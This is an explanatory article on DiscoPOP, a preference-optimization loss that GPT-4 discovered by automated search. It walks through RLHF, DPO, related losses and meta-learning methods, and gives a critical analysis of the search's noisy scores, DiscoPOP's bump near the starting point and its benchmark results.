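# DiscoPOP: Using Language Models to Discover Preference Optimization Algorithms

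## What does a preference optimization algorithm do?

DiscoPOP (Discovered Preference Optimization) is a loss function for training language models on human preferences. It turns a comparison between two answers into a number, which training then reduces. GPT-4 wrote it during an automated search run by researchers at the company Sakana AI, the University of Cambridge, and the Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) at Oxford. Lu, Holt and colleagues first released the result in June 2024, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

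Such a formula is needed because pretraining only teaches a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), so the network continues text instead of answering as an assistant would. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B behaves after pretraining alone. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar trivia about 2009.

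Developers fix much of this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers. But an example answer doesn't show which of two decent answers people would prefer. Comparisons are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. So the next stage uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two completions, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A preference optimization algorithm is a rule for adjusting the model to fit a set of these pairs.

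### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The older way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from the SFT model and has two stages.

Reward modeling comes first. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each completion y a score r(y). The pairs contain no scores, only choices, so the method needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 model of paired comparisons, under which only the gap between two scores matters:

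P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Then comes reward maximization. The model in training, now called the policy because reinforcement learning treats it as a probability distribution over completions, generates answers. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (typically one called PPO) adjusts the policy to raise this quantity:

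average reward − β · KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here is the policy's log-probability minus the reference model's, averaged over completions the policy generates. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference model. Without the penalty, the policy can end up generating text unlike the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or producing only a few high-scoring answers.

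This works, but it is complicated. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) criticizes PPO for adding separate reward and value networks that can each be about as large as the policy. The policy also has to generate new text throughout training, which is slow.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation below uses π(y) for the policy's probability of completion y and ref(y) for the reference model's, omitting the prompt from the notation.

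The KL-penalized objective has a known exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible policy is

π(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In words: take the reference model and boost each completion according to its reward. Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to one. Computing Z would mean summing over every possible completion, so the formula is no use as a recipe. It can still be turned around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

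r(y) = β · log(π(y)/ref(y)) + β · log Z

Now comes the useful accident. Bradley-Terry depends only on the difference between two rewards, and both completions in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same Z. Subtract one reward from the other and the unknown constant cancels:

r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β · (log(π(chosen)/ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/ref(rejected)))

The bracket on the right is the log-ratio difference, ρ. It measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen completion than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Under Bradley-Terry, then, the probability of the rater's choice is σ(βρ), and the loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of that:

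DPO loss = −log σ(βρ) = log(1 + exp(−βρ))

The loss needs only four log-probabilities per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. It doesn't use a reward model, and training doesn't require generating text. People call the method offline because it learns from a fixed dataset collected in advance.

In an invented example, the reference model gives the chosen completion a log-probability of −44 and the rejected one −46. After some training, the policy gives them −40 and −52.

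- Change for the chosen completion: −40 − (−44) = 4
- Change for the rejected completion: −52 − (−46) = −6
- ρ = 4 − (−6) = 10
- With β = 0.05, βρ = 0.5
- DPO loss = log(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.474

At the start of training the policy and the reference model are identical, so ρ = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. The policy has made progress on this pair: the implied probability of the rater's choice has gone from 50% to 62%. (The value β = 0.05 is the one Lu and colleagues held fixed while GPT-4 searched.)

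Each update raises the chosen completion's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's, weighted by σ(−βρ). The weight is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 for the pair above. It approaches 1 for pairs the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin, so training concentrates on these mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

The loss does not control how much of the change comes from each completion. If the chosen completion had fallen by 2 and the rejected one by 12, ρ would still be 10 and the loss would be the same, even though the policy would have become less likely to produce the answer people preferred.

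### One form, many losses

The logistic formula comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, asked what happens without it. They treated the task as ordinary binary classification, where the job is to tell which completion the rater chose and the sign of ρ is the guess. Statistics has decades' worth of loss functions for classification, and almost any of them will do here. The general form is

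loss = the average of f(βρ) over all preference pairs

and DPO is the case where f is the logistic loss. Two other human-designed methods also fit. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from Azar and colleagues, uses a squared loss, and Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses a hinge loss, the one behind support vector machines. Here they are with the loss each gives at β = 0.05 for several values of ρ:

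| Method | f(βρ) | ρ = −20 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 20 | ρ = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| IPO (squared) | (βρ − 1)² | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − βρ) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All three losses fall as ρ rises from zero, but they differ on the right-hand side of the table, where ρ is large. The logistic loss keeps shrinking without reaching zero, so raising ρ always reduces it. If raters always prefer one answer to another, this loss doesn't stop the policy from drifting arbitrarily far from the reference model. The hinge loss goes flat at ρ = 20, after which the pair no longer affects training. The squared loss rises again and penalizes overshooting, which was much of the point of IPO. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes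 IPO as a way to avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption and reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The shape of f, along with β, therefore helps limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, as the KL penalty did in RLHF.

The table tidies things up a little. The SLiC loss that Zhao and colleagues published has no reference model in it, and keeps the policy near the SFT model with an extra term that rewards imitation of a target answer. IPO also circulates in a differently scaled version, which is the one Lu and colleagues gave to GPT-4. In code, with ρ already computed, the three losses in that prompt come down to these lines:

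```
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * rho)         # DPO
loss = (rho - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2     # IPO
loss = relu(1 - beta * rho)            # SLiC
```

In this version, IPO's target for ρ at β = 0.05 is 10, compared with 20 in the table's version. The code for all three subtracts some log-probabilities and then applies one line, which is the only part that differs.

A program can therefore search for f. Each candidate is a few lines of code that take log-probabilities and return a number, and it can replace DPO's loss in an existing training script. Many options were also untried. Tang and colleagues listed textbook classification losses with no counterpart in preference training, including the exponential loss, exp(−βρ), which DiscoPOP later blended with DPO's logistic loss. Tang and colleagues set few conditions on f: it should be convex (curving upward, with no separate dips where training could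 get stuck), and it should slope downward at ρ = 0, so that training starts in the right direction.

It is less clear how much can be gained by changing f. Tang and colleagues found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model across their variants, once they had tuned β for each. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared DPO, IPO and a series of newer methods under one training protocol, sweeping at least six values of β and four learning rates in each main scenario. The advantages that earlier papers had reported often disappeared, and after tuning, every method did about as well as DPO or worse. The most important factor was whether a loss compares the two completions with each other or scores each on its own, and every loss of the form f(βρ) compares them. This is a reason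 to expect small gains from a new f, but it does not rule out a good one that nobody had thought of, which is what the DiscoPOP search hoped to find.

### How to score the result

A search also needs a way to compare trained models, and asking people is slow and expensive. Lu and colleagues used two benchmarks in which a stronger language model acts as the judge.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math and coding. GPT-4 grades the model's answer to each turn, and the model's score is the average of the 160 grades. Lu and colleagues give the grading scale as 0 to 10, but the original grading prompt starts at 1.

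AlpacaEval 2.0 gives 805 single instructions to the model and to a baseline, normally GPT-4 Turbo. It reports a win rate, which is the average probability that the model's answer is better, as estimated by a GPT-4 Turbo judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that fits a regression to the judge's verdicts and removes the part due to answer length, to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers.

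Correcting for answer length can change win rates substantially. Dubois and colleagues told one GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed, then compared its answers with its normal ones. Its uncorrected win rate ranged from 22.9% when concise to 64.3% when detailed. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. MT-Bench does not correct for length.

Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge and found that it agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench comparisons where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for close match-ups to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data with slightly different losses, are closely matched.

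### Where offline preference losses fit now

When DiscoPOP came out, preference training was usually the last big step in turning a raw model into an assistant. Now it is more often the middle step. Lambert, in the September 2026 edition of the book, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last stage, a program checks whether the model's math answer is right or its code passes the tests. This stage is online, meaning the model learns from its own new attempts.

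DPO is still used in this sequence. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe training the reasoning version of the Allen Institute for AI's open model family with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with gains at each stage. They report that DPO improved the model's reasoning beyond what imitation could provide and left it better prepared for reinforcement learning. The preference pairs have changed more than the loss function. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a preference dataset in which the chosen answer comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a far weaker 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the theory that the model being trained learns from the gap in quality.

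Iterative versions of DPO, which alternate training with new rounds of generated and labeled answers, have scored higher on academic benchmarks than offline versions, which train only on a fixed dataset. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments and traced much of this advantage to the separate preference model that labels the new answers, a component similar to the one DPO was designed to do without.

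## How did GPT-4 search for new losses, and how does that differ from earlier learned algorithms?

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a loss as code. A script trained a model with that loss and returned a score to GPT-4, which then proposed another. This is a form of meta-learning, which searches for a learning algorithm by training models with each candidate and scoring the results. Earlier FLAIR projects mostly did this by making random changes to the weights of a small neural network and moving toward the changes that helped. GPT-4 could instead draw on the published work on loss functions in its training data.

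### The search loop

1. The system prompt casts GPT-4 as a machine learning researcher who knows the literature on classification losses, asks it to be creative and tells it that β is 0.05. The first message then gives the code and MT-Bench scores of four human-designed losses: DPO (7.8875), SLiC's hinge loss (7.881), IPO (7.84) and a pairwise version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO (7.603).
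2. GPT-4 replies with three fields. "Thought" holds its reasoning, "name" a name for the loss, and "code" a Python function that takes the four log-probabilities and returns a loss for each preference pair.
3. The script runs unit tests on the function, for example to check that the output has the right shape. If a test fails, GPT-4 gets the error message and tries again, at no cost in training time.
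4. If the code passes, the script trains a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, which has already had supervised fine-tuning. It makes two passes over about 7,000 preference pairs, with β = 0.05 and the same learning rate for every candidate.
5. The trained model's MT-Bench score goes back into the conversation as the candidate's "fitness".

The conversation keeps the earlier proposals and scores, so GPT-4 can refine an idea or combine two of them.

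Lu and colleagues took the training recipe from Zephyr 7B Gemma, an open model trained with DPO, and replaced only the loss. This makes the comparison simple, but it favors losses that suit DPO's settings. A loss that needed a different β or learning rate would look bad here, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that tuning can erase much of the difference between losses.

Lu and colleagues evaluated about 100 losses. Each training run took around 30 minutes on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs, or four GPU-hours, so the whole search took roughly 400 GPU-hours, not counting the time spent generating and grading answers.

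### One run, proposal by proposal

The paper includes one full run of 18 proposals, which shows how GPT-4 used the scores. DiscoPOP came from a different run.

| Proposal | Idea | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPO with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ | 7.709 |
| 2 | DPO with a margin that varies by pair | 7.519 |
| 3 | DPO loss plus hinge loss | 7.738 |
| 4 | The same sum, weighted toward DPO | 7.856 |
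| 5 | A blend that shifts from DPO to hinge as ρ rises | 7.669 |
| 6 | DPO loss squared | 7.601 |
| 7 | Extra weight on pairs with low ρ | 7.841 |
| 8 | DPO with ρ divided by 2 | 7.869 |
| 9 | Label smoothing | invalid code |
| 10 | Label smoothing, second attempt | 6.425 |
| 11 | Less weight on "older" samples | 7.872 |
| 12 | Half weight on pairs with negative ρ | 7.941 |
| 13 | Proposal 12 with a margin of 0.2 | 7.613 |
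| 14–16 | Two triplet losses and a margin on each completion | invalid code |
| 17 | A margin on each completion, second attempt | 7.525 |
| 18 | A logistic loss scaled by how far the policy has moved | 7.331 |

Only proposal 12 beat DPO's 7.8875. GPT-4 named it the "performance adaptive decay" loss:

loss = w · log(1 + exp(−βρ)), where w = 0.9 if ρ ≥ 0 and 0.45 if ρ < 0

GPT-4's stated reason was that pairs the policy gets badly wrong might be outliers or errors, so they should count for less. This partly undoes DPO's emphasis on mistakes, which is reasonable if some of the labels are wrong.

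GPT-4's reasoning during the search was less impressive. After proposal 1, it wrote that the margin loss had outperformed the hinge and IPO losses, but the margin loss scored 7.709, lower than both. It then tried a second margin, which did worse. After proposal 3, it wrote that a score of 7.7375 slightly beat the DPO baseline, which was also false.

Proposal 10 contains a bug that the unit tests missed. The code gives the rater's choice a weight of 0.45 and its opposite a weight of 0.55, so the loss is lowest at ρ ≈ −4, slightly below the starting point of 0. Training therefore nudges the model toward the rejected answers, which would explain why the proposal's score of 6.425 was the lowest of the run. GPT-4 took the low score as a sign that label smoothing might not suit preference training, and moved on to other ideas.

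Proposal 11 was meant to give more weight to the policy's recent decisions, but the dataset is fixed and contains no such decisions. The code instead weights pairs by their position in a batch. Each GPU processes two pairs at a time, so the pairs get relative weights of 0.9 and 1 in an arbitrary order. The resulting loss is almost the same as DPO and scored almost the same. GPT-4 treated the score of 7.872 as mild support for the mistaken idea and refined it into proposal 12, the best loss in the run.

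The scores are also noisy, which is a bigger problem. With β = 0.05, the margin in proposal 1 changes the input to the logistic function by only 0.005, which changes the gradient by 0.25% at the start of training. Proposal 1 is practically the same as DPO, yet it scored 0.178 lower. Nearly all of that gap must be noise from training, the model's sampled answers or the judge, and the gap is more than three times proposal 12's 0.053 lead over DPO. Among 100 candidates scored this way, some would beat DPO by luck. A good score in the search is a reason to test a loss further, but weak evidence that the loss is better.

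Proposal 5, one of the failures, uses a sigmoid of ρ to move from the logistic loss to the hinge loss. DiscoPOP has the same structure, with the exponential loss in place of the hinge.

### The CIFAR-10 pilot

Lu and colleagues first tried the method on a problem that needs less compute, classifying small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. GPT-4 proposed losses for ResNet-18, a standard image network, and received each one's validation accuracy after five epochs of training. It began with a label-smoothed version of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and tuned the amount of smoothing. Then it tried a squared-error loss and combined the two, which clearly improved accuracy again. The discovered losses beat plain cross-entropy, and the best three also worked on other network architectures and in 100-epoch runs.

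In an ablation in the pilot, GPT-4 proposed losses without seeing any scores. It did worse and made fewer improvements as the search went on. So on this task GPT-4 did more than try known losses until one worked. The search was also robust when Lu and colleagues changed the sampling temperature, the order of past results in the prompt, and whether the prompt included earlier "thoughts" and failed code.

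But the no-feedback ablation covered only CIFAR-10. Accuracy over thousands of images is much less noisy than an average of 160 grades, so it is unclear how much the MT-Bench scores helped GPT-4 in the preference search.

### LPO: evolving a loss with guarantees

Two years before DiscoPOP, *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) used evolution to improve on PPO for training agents in simulated worlds. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The advantage A measures how much better or worse an action was, and the ratio r is its new probability divided by its old one. Large changes are risky because the estimates of A are noisy, so PPO removes the incentive to push r beyond a narrow band around 1.

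A theory called Mirror Learning treats that limit as one choice among infinitely many. Each update maximizes the expected advantage minus a drift function, which is a penalty for changing the policy. The drift function must be zero when the policy stays the same, must never be negative, and must have zero slope at the point of no change. If it meets these conditions, the theory guarantees that no update makes the agent worse and that the policy converges to an optimal one. (Real training only approximates each update, so the guarantee is theoretical.)

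Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) uses a small neural network as part of the drift function. The design ensures that this function meets the required conditions for any network weights. When r = 1, the network's inputs are all zero and it has no constant terms, so its output is also zero. A final step sets negative values to zero. The search starts close to PPO's drift function.

Evolution strategies then adjust the weights by adding random noise to make a population of variants, training an agent with each one, and shifting the weights toward the variants whose agents ended up with the highest returns. LPO used a population of 32 for 672 generations, or about 21,500 training runs. This took two days on four V100 GPUs because the simulated agents train quickly. At DiscoPOP's four GPU-hours per run, the same number of runs would take almost ten GPU-years. The practical reason to have a language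 model propose losses is that the candidates have to be good guesses when each test takes this much computation.

Lu, Kuba and colleagues evolved LPO on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and LPO beat PPO on robots it had not trained on. They also tried starting without PPO, using 350 accelerators for two days, but the result was much worse than LPO.

A neural network does not explain itself, so the researchers plotted how LPO's objective responds to r and A, and found two consistent features. For bad actions, LPO lowers the probability to a certain point and then pushes it back up, so the agent keeps trying them occasionally. For good actions, it gradually loses interest as r grows, and it stops chasing the most extreme advantages, which may be estimation errors. Both features keep the agent exploring. The researchers then wrote a formula with the same behavior and named it Discovered Policy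 Optimisation:

- For A ≥ 0, drift = ReLU(x − 2·tanh(x/2)), where x = (r − 1)·A
- For A < 0, drift = ReLU(x − 0.6·tanh(x/0.6)), where x = log(r)·A

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For an action with A = −1, the formula lowers the probability to about 56% of its old value and then counteracts further decreases. Discovered Policy Optimisation matched LPO's performance and takes only a few lines of code.

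GPT-4's search skipped this last stage because its candidates were already readable code. But it had no counterpart to the drift conditions. The search used unit tests to check that a loss would run, without testing whether its mathematical properties were sensible.

### OPEN: evolving the optimizer

FLAIR kept using evolution after DiscoPOP. One month later, *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?* (Goldie, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, which replaces the optimizer rather than the loss. The loss defines what to improve, and its gradient gives a direction for each parameter. The optimizer determines how far each parameter moves. Most researchers use a hand-designed optimizer called Adam.

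OPEN is a small recurrent network, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, and it runs separately for every parameter of the agent. Besides the parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients, it receives inputs aimed at known difficulties of reinforcement learning:

- how far training has progressed, both overall and on the current batch of data, because the data change as the agent changes
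- how inactive the neuron that the parameter feeds into has become, and how deep the parameter's layer is, because agents can lose the ability to learn new things (plasticity loss)

To help with exploration, OPEN can also add random noise to its updates, and it learns how much to add.

When Goldie and colleagues evolved and tested OPEN on the same game, it clearly beat every other optimizer in three of four simplified Atari games. An OPEN optimizer evolved on simple gridworlds also transferred to Craftax-Classic, a much more complex survival game. There it beat Adam tuned on the same gridworlds and came close to Adam tuned on Craftax-Classic itself.

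Evolving an optimizer with OPEN took on the order of one GPU-month, according to its paper, with 16 to 32 GPU-days for one environment and about 60 for several at once. DiscoPOP used 400 GPU-hours, or about 17 GPU-days, on faster hardware. The language model therefore did not dramatically reduce the total compute, though it made a search possible with far fewer training runs. OPEN also remains hard to interpret, and its paper offers only tentative explanations of what it does.

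### Evolving preference losses in simulation

Evolution can search for preference losses too, if the models are small enough. Alfano, Sapora and colleagues, including FLAIR's Jakob Foerster, did this with simulated MuJoCo robots in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024). A robot that already walks on four legs has to learn to avoid using one leg, from 1,280 pairs of recorded movements. The simulator provides the true reward, so scoring each loss doesn't require a language-model judge.

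The evolved losses did very well there, especially when some of the data was mislabeled. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels, agents trained with DPO earned an average reward of 1,519, while those trained with the best evolved loss earned 3,417. The agent that supplied the good examples earned 3,900.

But these losses didn't transfer well to language models. The more constrained searches rediscovered an existing method, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), and their losses performed about as well as it did. Losses from the freer searches did poorly. Alfano and colleagues suspect these had overfitted to the robot task, where the data cover most of the relevant situations. Language data are far sparser, which makes aggressive optimization riskier.

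One observation did transfer, which is that all the evolved losses keep pushing the model after the chosen answer has become more likely than the rejected one. The researchers used this to design a new loss by hand, with a gradual shift from imitation to preference training. On AlpacaEval, the best version had the highest raw win rate in all three combinations of model and dataset. After length correction, it led in two. In the third, Gemma 7B with the preference dataset from the DiscoPOP search, DPO scored 31.0% and the new loss 29.1%.

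Alfano and colleagues scored losses accurately and with little compute, but not on the kind of model the losses were meant for. Lu and colleagues did use that kind of model, but their scores were noisy and took a lot of compute.

### A direct comparison

In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared having a language model propose algorithms with evolving them and with several ways of compressing an evolved algorithm into a simpler one. They adapted DiscoPOP's prompts for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and asked it to improve the components that LPO and OPEN replace.

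| Component | Starting algorithm | Result for o3-mini's best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| LPO's drift function | PPO | Worst in the training environments, best in new ones |
| Optimizer with only basic inputs | Plain gradient descent | Best in both |
| OPEN without recurrence | Plain gradient descent | Failed in both |
| Recurrent OPEN | Adam | Better than the evolved OPEN in new environments |
| Learned Policy Gradient, a learned update rule from 2020 | None available | Could not run |

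The results for LPO make sense because o3-mini's proposals stayed close to PPO, which people designed to work across many tasks, while evolution fitted the training environments more tightly. In a sample conversation, PPO scores 0.970 and o3-mini's first proposal crashes. The corrected version, which Goldie and colleagues list as o3-mini's best for Ant, scores 0.975, and the next two proposals score 0.941 and 0.630.

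The results for recurrent OPEN were similar. The best proposal came early and closely resembled Adam, and later proposals that tried to use more of OPEN's inputs performed worse. Without recurrence, o3-mini could not write a working optimizer that used the extra inputs, even with a description of each one, and many of its proposals produced errors.

The optimizer results also make o3-mini look somewhat better than it is. Unlike the evolved optimizers, its proposals could use a learning rate that the researchers had tuned for the starting algorithm in each environment, including the test environments.

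Goldie and colleagues recommend having a language model propose an algorithm when its inputs are few and easy to understand, a good algorithm exists to start from, and settings can be tuned on the new task. They add that this advice may change as models improve. DiscoPOP's problem met the first two conditions, because the loss had four log-probabilities as inputs and DPO was a strong starting point.

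Cost limited each meta-training search to a single run. The finished algorithms were tested on 16 random seeds per environment, which shows how much each algorithm's results vary but not whether a second search would have found one as good.

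## What is the DiscoPOP loss, and does it beat DPO?

DiscoPOP blends DPO's logistic loss with the exponential loss, and shifts from one to the other as ρ rises. GPT-4 named it the "log ratio modulated loss". The formula is

loss = (1 − w) · log(1 + exp(−βρ)) + w · exp(−βρ), where w = σ(βρ/τ) and τ = 0.05

(The paper by Lu and colleagues gives the formula on two consecutive lines. The first line has a sign error, and this is the second.)

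At β = 0.05, the value used throughout the search, β and τ cancel and the weight w is σ(ρ). It is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.12 at ρ = −2 and 0.88 at ρ = 2. The weight therefore shifts almost completely from one loss to the other within a few units of ρ, while both losses change over tens of units.

| ρ | Weight on exponential loss | DPO loss | DiscoPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.00 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
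| −5 | 0.01 | 0.826 | 0.829 |
| −2.37 | 0.09 | 0.754 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.658 | 0.878 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.576 | 0.777 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.368 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.127 | 0.135 |

The blend makes sense at both ends of the table. For pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, DiscoPOP uses the logistic loss, whose slope never exceeds β. The slope of the exponential loss at ρ = −100 is about 148 times its slope at zero, so a few mislabeled pairs could dominate training. For pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, DiscoPOP uses the exponential loss, which keeps pushing the policy harder than DPO does, with a slope 61% steeper at ρ = 10 and 37% steeper at ρ = 20.

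The middle of the table is stranger. Between ρ = −2.37 and ρ = 1.44, DiscoPOP's loss goes up as the policy improves.

### A bump at the starting point

The switch from the logistic loss to the exponential loss causes the bump. The exponential loss is higher at every value of ρ, so the combined loss rises during the switch. The switch happens over such a narrow range of ρ that this rise outweighs the slow decline of the two losses.

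Every pair starts training at ρ = 0, in the middle of the bump, where the slope is about +0.039 for DiscoPOP and −0.025 for DPO. Training reduces the loss, so DiscoPOP's first step on a pair favors the rejected completion, with a push about one and a half times as strong as DPO's push toward the chosen one. DiscoPOP meets neither of the conditions Tang and colleagues had set for a loss, which were that it be convex and slope downward at zero.

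GPT-4 does not seem to have intended this. With ρ already computed, its code comes down to two lines:

```
w = sigmoid(rho)
loss = (1 - w) * -logsigmoid(beta * rho) + w * exp(-beta * rho)
```

The second line multiplies ρ by β wherever ρ appears, and the first line leaves β out. Lu and colleagues found that four other losses from the search also use ρ without first multiplying it by β. Changing β changes the shape of such a loss, although β is supposed to control only how far the policy moves. They later repaired the formulas by dividing by τ = 0.05, which leaves the loss unchanged at β = 0.05 and makes it a function of βρ alone, like DPO.

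The repair also preserves the bump, DiscoPOP's most unusual property, which is a side effect of the missing β. If GPT-4 had written `sigmoid(beta * rho)`, the switch would have been 20 times slower and the loss would have sloped downward everywhere, with a starting slope of −0.034, somewhat steeper than DPO's.

The bump could still be a lucky accident. Lu and colleagues suggest that it might act as a curriculum or add useful randomness, but they did not compare DiscoPOP with a version that has β in the weight. Their closest comparison is another discovered loss, a fixed, equal mix of the logistic and exponential losses, which has no bump and did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval. But unlike DiscoPOP, it also applies the exponential loss to badly misranked pairs, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

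It is also unclear how training gets past the bump. If each pair moved smoothly downhill by itself, it would go from 0 to −2.37 and stay there. In practice most pairs end up past the bump, presumably because updates are coarse and each one changes many pairs at once. The pairs that don't get past it may explain why DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy at ranking evaluation pairs among the four losses in Lu and colleagues' training curves (DPO, SLiC, DiscoPOP and the "performance adaptive decay" loss), even though its MT-Bench score was higher than DPO's.

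### Does the bump catch noisy labels?

A more specific explanation from Lu and colleagues is that the dip at −2.37 could trap pairs with noisy or incorrect labels, so that the policy stops fitting them. They checked this on IMDb movie reviews, where the preferred completion is the more positive one and a classifier separately scores each completion's sentiment. Labels are most likely to be wrong when the two scores in a pair are nearly equal. After training, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the dip and the peak, and their scores differed by 0.98 on average, compared with 3.86 across the whole dataset.

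The paper's figures need two corrections. Lu and colleagues give the positions of the dip and the peak as values of βρ, but the losses they list, 0.7859 and 0.8783, fit the formula only if the positions are values of ρ. At βρ = −2.37, the loss would be 2.46. They also seem to have swapped two averages. Their table gives a mean difference of 4.09 for the 6.22% of pairs below the dip and 1.14 for the 92.43% above the peak. With the 1.35% in between included, the overall mean would be 1.32. Swapping the two averages gives 3.86, which matches the reported overall mean.

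The swap weakens the explanation. Pairs below the dip have a mean difference of 1.14, close to the 0.98 for pairs inside the region, and are more than four times as numerous. Ambiguous pairs are therefore common wherever the policy has failed to learn the label, and only a small share of them fall in the bump. DPO would probably also leave ambiguous pairs near or below zero, since they are hard to learn under any loss. The paper doesn't include the same breakdown for a model trained with DPO, which would be needed to show that the bump does something useful.

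### Results on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

Lu and colleagues tested the seven best losses from the search on other tasks. The table gives their MT-Bench scores, win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, and win rates against human-preferred summaries on TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task. "LC" means length-controlled. The official DPO model is the published Zephyr 7B Gemma, whose training recipe Lu and colleagues copied.

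| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) | AlpacaEval LC (%) | TL;DR (%) | TL;DR LC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 12.81 | 88.27 | 82.82 |
| DPO, official model | 7.810 | 11.99 | 14.73 | – | – |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 10.67 | 13.16 | 83.02 | 63.41 |
| KTO, pairwise | 7.603 | 12.57 | 13.58 | 85.34 | 80.26 |
| Dynamic blended adaptive quantile (DBAQL) | 7.978 | 10.68 | 11.41 | 84.71 | 78.68 |
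| Adaptive quantile (AQL) | 7.953 | 11.11 | 13.63 | 81.87 | 68.89 |
| Performance adaptive decay (PADLL) | 7.941 | 14.07 | 14.89 | 88.54 | 76.13 |
| Adaptive quantile feedback (AQFL) | 7.931 | 13.63 | 15.55 | 85.03 | 76.23 |
| Half logistic, half exponential (CELL) | 7.925 | 10.27 | 12.26 | 86.33 | 73.72 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 | 14.78 | 87.63 | 81.88 |
| Policy focused (PFL) | 7.900 | 8.15 | 10.67 | 79.84 | 69.23 |

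The MT-Bench results are no reason to prefer DiscoPOP to DPO. DiscoPOP came sixth of the seven discovered losses on MT-Bench, the benchmark that guided the search. Its average score is 0.028 higher than DPO's, which is about 4.5 points in total across 160 grades. The two DPO models, trained with the same loss and recipe, differ by 0.078, almost three times as much.

DBAQL, which had the highest MT-Bench score in the search, shows how little these scores can mean. It mixes the logistic and exponential losses according to how much ρ varies within a batch. But each GPU handled two pairs at a time, and once their ρ values differ by 3, the logistic loss gets 99% of the weight. DBAQL is then almost the same as DPO with ρ divided by 0.9, which is equivalent to raising β from 0.05 to about 0.056. It scored below DPO on both AlpacaEval measures.

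DiscoPOP looks best on AlpacaEval. The paper's headline result is that DiscoPOP has a 13.21% win rate against GPT-4, compared with 11.23% for DPO. The standard errors are 1.02 and 0.97 points, so the difference is about 1.4 standard errors if the two results are independent. This suggests an improvement, but it could easily be chance. After length correction, the gap is still about two points (14.78% for DiscoPOP and 12.81% for DPO), and the standard errors are smaller, at about 0.67 points each.

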